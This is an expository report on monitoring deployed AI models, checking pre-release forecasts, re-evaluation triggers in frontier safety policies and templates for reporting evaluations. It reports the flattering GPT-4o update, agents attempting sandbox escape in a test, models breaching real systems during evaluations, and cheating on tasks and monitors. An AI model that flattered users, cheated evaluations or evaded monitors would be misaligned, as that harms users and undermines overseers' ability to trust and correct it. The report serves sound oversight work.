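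For AI services, the hardest problem may be that companies detect and record events differently. A company that looks harder will find more, as with the cases that OpenAI reported about itself, and dividing by exposure doesn't correct for that. Two companies can compare their results fairly only by applying the same detection method to similar use, or by correcting for the share of planted violations that each company's method misses.

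### Obstacles that NIST's workshops recorded

In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST held two small workshops and one large one on monitoring AI systems in use. Participants came from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with published research and sorted the obstacles common to all kinds of monitoring into five groups.

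- **Methods.** Participants found it unclear what to measure, which tools to trust and what to do about an anomaly. Measures that suit one use often don't suit another.
- **Visibility.** Developers, hosts and the companies that build applications each see only part of a system. People who find a problem may not know where to report it.
- **Pace of change.** Suppliers add features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them, and human reviewers can't keep up with the volume of use.
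- **Incentives.** Customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Companies compete on speed and gain little from reporting their own incidents.
- **Resources.** Monitoring takes computing power, staff time and expertise. Long tasks by agents are especially expensive to check.

Some kinds of monitoring face other obstacles. Developers often lack reliable correct answers to compare a live system's outputs with, and those they do get may come late. Logs may be scattered over many computers. Some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual could recognise an incident. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. By the time such approval comes, the developer may have replaced the model.

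The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is. NIST took notes instead of recording the sessions, the comments are anonymous, and Rao and colleagues don't rank the obstacles by importance. The findings also predate the widespread use of today's more independent agents, which has probably worsened the problems of cost and visibility.

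### Documenting impacts, and what it costs

Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, set out four practices for companies that provide general-purpose models:

- **Share usage information,** such as use by region, sector and purpose, including high-risk sectors.
- **Enable and share research on effects on society,** using indicators of changes in work, environmental costs and the spread of AI-generated content.
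- **Report incidents and policy violations,** together with what the company did about them.
- **Share user feedback,** in summary form, and explain how the company follows it up.

Pratt and Tanjaya developed the list through working groups and a workshop, then looked for evidence that companies follow it. They found that companies collect some of this information but generally don't share it. Providers of closed models monitor for abuse, for example, but seldom publish summaries of the results. Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude were an early exception. Outsiders such as academics and campaign groups did much of the research on work and the environment.

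For indicators of social change, Pratt and Tanjaya accept that it may be impossible to trace an effect to a particular model. If fewer companies hire junior translators, a developer can't work out how much of the decline its model caused, but it can supply the usage figures an economist would need to study the question.

The reason to collect more data is that, without it, nobody can tell a rare fault from a common one or notice harm that builds up slowly. But there are serious objections. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names doesn't always protect them, because the time and details of a conversation can identify someone. Small companies may not be able to afford monitoring. Publishing figures can also reveal trade secrets or help people who want to sue.

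Sampling considerably reduces both the expense of monitoring and the number of conversations the developer looks at. Suppose an automated check costs one cent per conversation. Checking all of 10 million daily conversations would cost $100,000 a day, while checking a random sample of 100,000, or 1%, would cost $1,000. If the sample contained 35 cases of some fault, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 24 to 49 per 100,000, which is precise enough for most decisions about common faults.

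A sample is nearly useless for catching a rare catastrophe, however. If a model has 10 million conversations a day and about one of them involves something terrible, a 1% sample would take 100 days on average to include a case. Automated screening of all use seems justified for the few harms that are severe enough, such as help with a biological weapon. The developer should limit that screening to those harms, state publicly that it takes place, and let human reviewers read only the conversations it flags.

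Secrecy is the weakest of the three objections, at least as a reason not to publish rates. Williams and colleagues published misbehaviour rates for several ChatGPT models without revealing how many conversations the service handles. Outsiders can compare these rates over time, but they can't calculate how many people a fault affects. A developer that considers its total traffic confidential could give the figure to a regulator or publish a range.

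OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot get evidence from real use, because companies usually can't share private conversations. Vadlamani and colleagues likewise describe outside researchers as mostly limited to sending inputs to a system and studying the outputs. Using conversations that users have deliberately donated would be a better solution than giving many more people access to private ones, although donors may not resemble other users.

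### What nobody can see after an open-weight release

Without logs from other people's computers, the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many people use the model, for what purpose, with which safeguards removed, or after what further training. Download figures are a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve a million customers while another is never used. Without knowing how much a model is used, nobody can calculate an incident rate, and a fall in reported incidents may only mean that people have stopped reporting them.

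Some evidence is still available from companies that host the model for others, which have usage records, and from businesses that disclose that a product runs on it. Researchers can also survey users or study modified versions that people have published. Meta has a form for reporting bad output from its open Llama models. These sources over-represent people who act openly. Someone who privately runs a modified model to commit fraud will not appear in any of them unless the police find the computer.

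Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks the use of open models, and recommend that the models' developers agree with hosting services and application builders on who monitors what. Such agreements would help with accidents and ordinary faults, but would probably do little about deliberate misuse, since criminals can avoid the hosts that cooperate.

### Checking predictions against what happened

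A prediction made before release informs the release decision. Comparing it with what happens after release shows how far to trust the next prediction. Williams and colleagues tested a prediction method they call deployment simulation. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted how often these answers contained each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model.

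The table gives rates for GPT-5.4 in five of the 20 categories, as cases per 100,000 answers. The last column shows whether the simulation or the previous model's rate was closer to the actual rate.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Forecast |
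| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Forecast |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Old rate |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with an existing OpenAI test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing test predicted 7.

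The simulation did not clearly beat the much simpler assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

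The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own period of use. Because the model and the kind of conversation now matched real use, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the real service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict how people's habits will change.

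The timing of the forecasts also affects how much they prove. OpenAI publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, but replaced them on 20 April after improving the method. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so it made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but too late to inform the decision to release the model. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing against. Both corrections made its method look worse, which is some reason to trust the account.

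Other developers could use the procedure without the simulation. Before release, they would write down the expected rate of each fault with a range, the definition of the fault, the users and dates covered, and the exact instructions for the grader. They would also record the simplest alternative forecast, usually the previous model's rate, because a complicated method isn't worth using if it is no more accurate than that.

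A developer can then use its past forecasting errors to set a safety margin. Suppose it will accept at most 20 cases of some fault per 100,000 answers. If its earlier forecasts were up to five times too low, it should release the model only when the forecast is 4 or less. It would need a forecast below 1 to allow for an error as large as the one on calculator hacking.

The dates of measurements matter because rates change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. New instructions from the developer or a change in what people ask could be responsible. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 between 7 and 21 days after release. A developer that measures only once can easily mistake an unusual fortnight for a failed forecast. Repeating the measurement every month and recording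 every change to the system would help to tell the two apart.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to base a release decision on.

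Predictions about catastrophes are much harder to check. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. If a developer predicts that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon, a year without an attack may mean that the prediction was right or that no capable person tried. The developer can still check the assumptions behind the prediction, such as how many banned users open new accounts or how long a newly published jailbreak works before someone fixes it.

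### What to keep when a model is withdrawn

A model produces no new evidence after it is withdrawn, but questions about it may continue for years. A user may discover long afterwards that an assistant gave dangerous medical advice, or a court may want to know how often an agent ignored its instructions. Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. A developer should therefore decide before release what information it will keep.

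| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A secured copy of the model, with its instructions, tools and safeguards | Reproducing a failure that somebody reports later |
| Totals of use, by month and type of task | Calculating incident rates and comparing them with the next model's |
| Incident reports and the decisions that followed | Testing whether the next model has the same faults |
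| Forecasts, definitions and the grading system | Measuring the next model in the same way |
| Conversations that users agreed to share, for as long as they and the law allow | Giving the next model realistic situations before its release |
| A list of customers, dependent products and known copies | Warning people when an old fault comes to light |

The grading system is easy to forget because it isn't part of the product. OpenAI had to recalculate some GPT-5 results after changing its graders, because the old figures were no longer comparable with those for newer models. A developer that has deleted the old answers can't regrade them, and won't know whether a higher failure rate comes from a worse model or a stricter grader. If it can't keep the answers for privacy reasons, it should run both graders on the same sample before retiring the old one.

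Keeping the model itself is also risky if the developer withdrew it because it was dangerous, since criminals could steal the stored copy or another team could switch it back on by mistake. That risk is probably worth taking while claims about the model's past behaviour remain unsettled, provided the copy is encrypted, stored on a computer without a network connection, and can be opened only if two people agree.

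## When a change calls for a new evaluation

A developer can replace nearly every part of an AI product within a year without changing its name. An assistant may get new weights in March, new instructions in April and a web browser in May, while its daily users notice only slightly different answers. An evaluation of the March version doesn't cover the May version. But repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, because some earlier results still apply after most changes.

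### What each change leaves standing

| What changes | Evidence that mostly still holds | Evidence that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through further training or compression | Threat models, expected uses, tests of filters that work separately from the model | Propensities and refusals; findings that the model lacks an ability |
| Instructions | Capability tests in which testers already tried the best prompts they could find | Rates of behaviour in ordinary use |
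| Tools | Findings that the model can do something without them | Findings of inability; how often an agent exceeds its permissions |
| Surrounding software, such as memory or scaffolding | Tests of single answers by the bare model | Tests of long tasks; tests of monitoring that relied on the old software |
| Safeguards | Tests with the safeguards off | Success rates of attacks; rates of needless refusal |
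| Users | Tests of what the model can do | Usage estimates, incident rates, uplift for the new group, remaining risk |
| What attackers know | Behaviour with ordinary users | Safeguard tests; upper limits on capability found with older methods |

When a developer gives a model a new tool or more access, earlier findings that it can do a task usually still hold, but findings that it can't may not. An agent that broke into a practice network without internet access can presumably still do so with access, but if it failed without access, evaluators have to test it again. When a developer removes a tool, the model's earlier failures usually still hold, and evaluators have to retest the tasks it could do.

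Changes to instructions can matter more than a round of training, even though they look harmless because anyone can read them. In Anthropic's Siren test, agents rarely tried to leave the sandbox once the instructions described its rules. An engineer who deletes that description to save computing time could therefore bring back most of the escape attempts without changing the model.

The case in the last row of the table is the easiest to overlook, because the developer has changed nothing. OpenAI treats the abilities it elicits from a model in any single effort as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it, since prompting methods and scaffolding keep improving. Its Preparedness Framework says OpenAI watches for such improvements and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

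New evidence can also overturn a judgement about a model that has not changed. OpenAI left Astra's cybersecurity rating open in August 2026 but rated the model Critical after further evaluations, according to its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. The evidence may come from a competitor's incident, and a developer that waited for one of its own would have no reason to look for similar problems in its models. Anthropic said that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

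### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing each change separately isn't always enough, as OpenAI learned from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

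The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. The company released the model on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called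 this the wrong decision.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then checked whether users approved. A good result could mean that the answers were better or that the model had become more ingratiating. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent, because OpenAI had not trained the model to please them.

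OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored an earlier version, which took about a day. Going back to a version has an advantage over repairing it, because most of the evidence about the old version applies again. OpenAI also announced changes to its process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the A/B results were good.
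- It would add tests for flattery to those that inform a release.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users opt in to try a version early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These are sensible changes, but the account covers only one failure and doesn't show how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If that happens with every second update, letting any uneasy tester veto a release would stop most of them. Running a targeted test whenever testers are uneasy would probably work better. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, written 200 conversations in which a user proposes something unwise, and compared how often the old and new versions praised the idea. That would have taken a few days, about as long as the update was in use.

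### Ten small steps down

The GPT-4o update made the model noticeably worse all at once. A gradual decline is harder to catch because each version may pass its test.

Suppose an assistant's safeguards stop 95% of a fixed set of attacks, and the developer allows an update to lower this score by up to 2 percentage points. The developer then releases ten updates, each of which lowers the score by 1 point.

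| Version | Score | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | | |
| Update 1 | 94% | −1, passes | −1, passes |
| Update 2 | 93% | −1, passes | −2, passes |
| Update 3 | 92% | −1, passes | −3, flagged |
| Update 10 | 85% | −1, passes | −10, flagged |

In a hypothetical series of ten updates, a model's safeguards lose 10 points in total, but every update passes because the developer compares it only with its predecessor. Comparing each update with the original model, using the same tolerance, would flag the third. The developer should therefore keep a fixed baseline, preferably the last version that went through a full assessment.

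The 10-point loss also triples an attacker's chance of success, since 5 attacks in 100 got through at the start and 15 do after ten updates. For a safeguard that stops 99.5% of attacks, a single update that lowers that rate by 1 percentage point would triple the attacker's chance, from 0.5% to 1.5%, and still pass a 2-point tolerance. For severe harms, developers should set the tolerance relative to the baseline failure rate, for instance by allowing it to rise by no more than a fifth.

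In practice the scores are noisy. With 500 attacks per test, the measured difference between two versions that score near 95% could easily be off by 2.7 points in either direction, which is more than the tolerance. With 5,000 attacks, the error shrinks to less than 1 point. A developer that can run only 500 will sometimes flag a harmless update and sometimes miss a real loss, even with the right baseline.

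After a flag, the team will probably examine the third update and find nothing unusual, because that update did no more damage than the first two. The team has to look at all the changes since the baseline. It may decide to accept the loss, say because the old filter blocked too many harmless questions. But if it makes the third update the new baseline, the safeguards can lose another 2 points before anyone has to decide again. Someone outside the team that wants to ship the update should approve a new baseline and record why.

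The test can change even if the baseline stays the same. Its questions become less useful as developers fix the failures they reveal and attackers invent new methods. When the developer writes new questions, it should run them on both the baseline version and the current one, which is another reason to keep working copies of old versions.

### The triggers in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its first version, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval, requiring evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of post-training improvements. It had found that the three-month interval made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) describes the incident behind the change in its log of policy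 updates: one round of evaluations finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. Some tests in that period still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months instead of with each release. Under version 3.4, in effect since July, each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model then available to the public, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must also discuss safeguards that changed since the last report and decisions made during that time to use certain risky models internally.

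Anthropic must publish a separate analysis earlier in two cases. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. In this second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

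Two OpenAI documents set different triggers for testing. The Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires testing for every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, for agents that substantially advance the frontier (even if only staff use them), and for significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights and adding major features. Smaller updates and "distilled" models, which a developer trains to imitate a larger model, need testing only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly.

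That last condition is circular, because a developer learns of an unexpected rise mainly by testing. It works only if every update gets at least a quick automated test. The framework includes such tests, called "scalable evaluations", and "deep dives", which use experts or laboratory studies to check the tests' results. These triggers may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

The second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026), explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. Under it, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example after further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. They don't need one if their capabilities have not materially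 changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or OpenAI considers them "similarly safe or safer".

These exceptions come from the EU's code of practice, which most of this part of the document follows. The code lets a developer call a model similarly safe if the developer foresees no new way for it to cause the harm in question, the model scores no higher than a reference model on light tests of the relevant abilities, and no known difference between the two would raise the risk. This comparison could drift in the same way as the safeguard score if each model served as the reference for the next. To limit this danger, the code generally allows only a model that has been through the full assessment to serve as a reference. It also says that a developer that deliberately changes a model should finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on the market.

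Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures, which outsiders could check, with a plan to test the most powerful models "regularly" and to set alert levels low enough to give warning before the next round of tests. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind was now relying on a judgement that outsiders mostly can't check. Google has revised the framework since, so this wording may no longer apply.

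The table shows whether the Anthropic and OpenAI documents require a response to each of six changes. "No" means only that the document doesn't require one before the next regular report or check. Both companies also test their models in other ways.

| Change | Anthropic's policy: separate analysis? | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: new testing? | OpenAI's governance framework: updated report? |
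|---|---|---|---|
| A much riskier model enters internal use | Yes, within 30 days of that finding | Yes, if it is an agent that substantially advances the frontier | Only in some cases |
| Customers may now fine-tune the model | No | Yes, if the old reports no longer fit | Yes, if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| An agent gets access to the internet | No | Yes, if the old reports no longer fit | Yes, if the risk rises materially |
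| Somebody publishes an easy jailbreak | No | A review of the safeguards | Yes, if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| The model flatters more but is no more capable | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Ten updates each weaken the safeguards slightly | No | Only if somebody adds up the losses | Perhaps, at the six-month check |

The policies are best at catching large increases in capability. They are much weaker on changes in behaviour, partly because they concern catastrophic risks, which don't include an assistant flattering its users. But this weakness could matter for catastrophic risks too. An agent could become more likely to try to get around its monitor without becoming more capable, and OpenAI's first exception to the six-month update mentions only capabilities. Adding "or propensities" to the exception would be an easy fix.

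Outsiders have also found such commitments vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% on risk treatment, the part of the assessment that includes continuous monitoring. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54% on that part, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

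Stelling and colleagues criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave a company free to do nothing. OpenAI's governance framework, published five months later, says that the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when a model changes. The study also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, although Anthropic did explain why it moved from three months to six. The study's scores measure companies' written commitments, which may overstate or understate what they do. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's governance framework.

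### What a fixed interval misses

Suppose a company following Anthropic's timetable publishes a Risk Report on 31 March with a coverage date of 1 March, and the next on 30 September with a coverage date of 31 August. A change made on 2 March may first appear in a report almost seven months later. A model that the company releases in April and replaces in July appears in neither, unless it was capable enough to require a separate analysis. (It would normally have a system card, which Anthropic says it holds to a lower standard of thoroughness than its Risk Reports.)

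Periodic checks will almost always miss short episodes. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days, so a one-day check every six months would have had roughly a 2% chance of falling during that time.

Regular intervals are still useful because a report comes due even if nobody notices a trigger or admits that it has occurred, which people often have to do while under pressure to release a product. A periodic report also makes its writers look at all the changes together, which is how they would notice ten small losses. Dropping the requirement to produce one with every release was a reasonable trade for more thorough reports, as long as quick tests cover the updates in between, because the off-cycle triggers are too narrow to cover them alone.

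### How much testing is worth its cost

Suppose a developer updates its assistant every two weeks and needs four weeks for a full reassessment. Reassessing all 26 updates in a year would take 104 weeks of a team's work, and each result would arrive after the next version had replaced the one tested. If the developer instead ran a one-day regression test on every update, six one-week targeted tests and two full reassessments, the work would take about 19 weeks.

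Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each of the year's 26 updates goes through 20 comparisons, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team will investigate about 26 false alarms a year. People who have investigated that many are likely to dismiss the next one without investigating. The team can avoid most of these investigations by first repeating a flagged test on fresh questions. The quick tests also need their own questions, separate from those held out for verdicts.

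Infrequent testing also leaves faults undetected for longer. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test is sure to find it, it will go unnoticed for an average of three months with a test every six months, and one week with a test every two weeks. Whether more frequent testing is worth the expense depends on the harm the fault could do. Slightly worse poetry would be tolerable for three months, but an easy jailbreak that gives useful help with a biological weapon would not, and restoring an older version of the model could not undo the damage.

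The tests that take the least work should therefore run automatically, and the decision to run more demanding ones should depend on what changed and how bad a mistake would be. No developer or regulator has adopted the levels below, and the times are rough estimates.

| Level | When to use it | What to run | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick regression test (hours to a day) | Every update, including new wording in the instructions | Fixed tests of refusals, flattery, honesty and permissions, compared with the baseline | The update waits for the result |
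| Targeted test (days) | A new tool, filter or group of users; a flag from the quick test; testers' unease | New questions about whatever evidence has lapsed | The update waits; existing users keep the old version |
| Light round on all serious threats (one to two weeks) | New weights; several changes at once; six months since the last round | Automated capability, propensity and safeguard tests on the complete system | The new version goes to staff or a few users at most |
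| Deep dive on one threat (weeks) | A score close to a threshold; a new method of attack; a serious incident anywhere in the industry | Full elicitation, expert attackers and, where relevant, an uplift study | The developer restricts the feature concerned |
| Full reassessment (weeks to months) | A new base model; publication of the weights; much greater autonomy; a false assumption in the safety argument | Every kind of evidence in the release decision, with a new baseline | No wider access; withdrawal or a pause if the old argument no longer holds |

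If a change fits two levels, the developer should use the more demanding one. The GPT-4o update needed at least the third level because it combined several changes to the training. It also needed a targeted test of flattery because of the testers' unease. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions needs only the first level, which would take a machine a few hours and a person a few minutes.

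## Recording the information and letting outsiders check it

By the time outsiders read about a test, the developer has often replaced the version of the model that was tested. Outsiders then can't repeat the test, so they have to rely on what the evaluators wrote down, which is sometimes little more than a percentage.

### What one score leaves out

Almost every result needs a confidence interval, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions the model would probably score between 74% and 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

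Overlapping confidence intervals are only a rough guide to whether two models differ. With 1,000 questions, the intervals for scores of 83% and 87% would overlap slightly at around 85%, but two equally good models would score at least four points apart only about 1% of the time. Evaluators who compare models should therefore give an interval for the difference between their scores.

Even with an interval, readers still lack most of what they need. Suppose the 83% comes from a test of whether a model can find faults in laboratory procedures, and the developer has promised extra biology filters for any model that scores above 70%. A usable record of that (invented) result could look like this:

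| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether general release needs extra biology filters; the 70% rule dates from 1 February |
| Configuration | Checkpoint 14, in a version trained to refuse less; filters off; web search on |
| Date | 3–5 March 2026; the result lapses if the weights or tools change |
| Test | 100 short-answer questions that nobody had used to train the model or choose a checkpoint |
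| Elicitation | The best of four prompts, chosen on 30 other questions; one attempt per question |
| Grading | Another model graded every answer; two biologists regraded 50 and disagreed with it on 3 |
| Result | 83 correct; 95% interval from 74% to 89% |
| Comparison | Previous model with the same settings: 61 correct; twelve biologists with web search: 58% on average |
| Who ran it | Four members of the developer's own safety team |
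| Left out | The text of the questions; repeated attempts; five questions that testers discarded as ambiguous after seeing the answers |

The whole interval lies above 70%, so the developer has to add the filters. The five discarded questions in the last row are a reason to check that conclusion. If the model failed all of them, its score would be 83 of 105, or 79%, and the interval would reach down to about 70%. But an attacker can ask the same question several times, which the testers didn't try, so the score is more likely to be too low than too high. The record also shows that the testers had switched the filters off, so the result is no evidence of how safe the released product is.

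Who ran a test and on what terms can matter as much as the number of questions. METR (2026) began its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It listed the versions it could use, including one without guardrails, and said it could read the model's raw reasoning. It also warned that its main measurement, of how long a task the model can complete, depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A reader who saw only that measurement in a chart would not learn about the terms of the test or the effect of cheating on the result.

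### Five templates for reporting

Researchers have designed several templates so that evaluators don't have to decide from scratch what to disclose. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist of what to report about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's results, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation.

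STREAM's part on interpretation is the most demanding. Developers should state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they wrote this down beforehand, how much time people had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone disagreed. The part on test construction deals with a more ordinary problem, which is that readers can't compare scores on a modified test with scores on the original unless the developer documents the changes. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test could still get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

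*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation: who the evaluators are, how the developer chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators should also state when the result will become out of date, for instance after substantial further training.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each report 0 (no information), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine components. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how evaluators were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 gave no information on integrity. Scores varied even within one company,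 with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The low scores are therefore harder to excuse, since a sentence or two would have raised many of them. Reporting may have improved since, and METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of what the scored reports lacked.

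*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides 27 questions for describing a test rather than a particular result. They cover who made the test, what it measures, where its data come from, how it works and how reliable it is. The paper also distinguishes four purposes: developing a model (formative), selecting one (summative), deciding on deployment (summative), and research. It warns that these purposes often conflict, because developers want speed and details about errors, whereas people deciding on deployment need thorough coverage of rare failures.

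Filling in forms takes time, and evaluators often don't do it. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a tool that assembles records automatically from existing databases. The tool traces each headline score to a specific benchmark, subset and metric. For example, "99% on MATH" might refer to accuracy on the advanced part of one 500-question version.

The researchers applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a result for a given model on a given benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the databases don't cover, and most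 of these benchmarks are unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The disagreement is still a good reason to distrust a score that nobody else has reproduced.

| Template | What it documents | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A chemical or biological benchmark test of one model | Evidence that would overturn the conclusion; disagreements | Evaluators' pay and independence |
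| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an evaluation | Access, resources, selection and payment | Statistical detail, which depends on the method |
| Eval Factsheets | A test, whichever model takes it | Intended purpose; sources of data; risk of contamination | The result for a particular model |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | The exact source of each score; comparison between reporters | Decisions that evaluators never published |
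| Canadian guidance | Any evaluation | What to withhold, and from whom | A fixed checklist |

To report a test that informs a release, a developer could use STREAM's checklist and add Audit Cards' fields on access and integrity. Most of STREAM's items apply equally well to cybersecurity. Automated collection is better suited to showing which companies regularly leave out information.

### The European Union's Model Report

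The EU's code of practice makes much of this information compulsory for developers that sign its Safety and Security chapter. They have to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model the chapter covers. It must contain:

- a description of the model, its capabilities and propensities, how the developer made it, and how people use it or probably will;
- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
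- the results of the risk analysis and evaluations, including how testers elicited and scored the model's answers, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and security measures;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part.

The random samples are especially useful because the developer can't choose flattering ones. Five are enough to show whether the questions are sensible and the grading is fair, but they will usually miss rare failures. If 2% of answers were dangerous, five samples would include a dangerous one only about 10% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

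The public sees much less. Developers have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details from it.

### Three levels of access to a model

Readers of even a complete record have to trust whoever wrote it. Outsiders can check some of it by testing the model themselves, but developers often give them little access and little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access so that companies, evaluators and regulators can at least describe it in the same terms. The questions in the table are examples.

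| Level | What evaluators get | What they can find out | What they still can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | Can we get a dangerous answer out of the model, or past its filters? | How close did the model come when it failed? |
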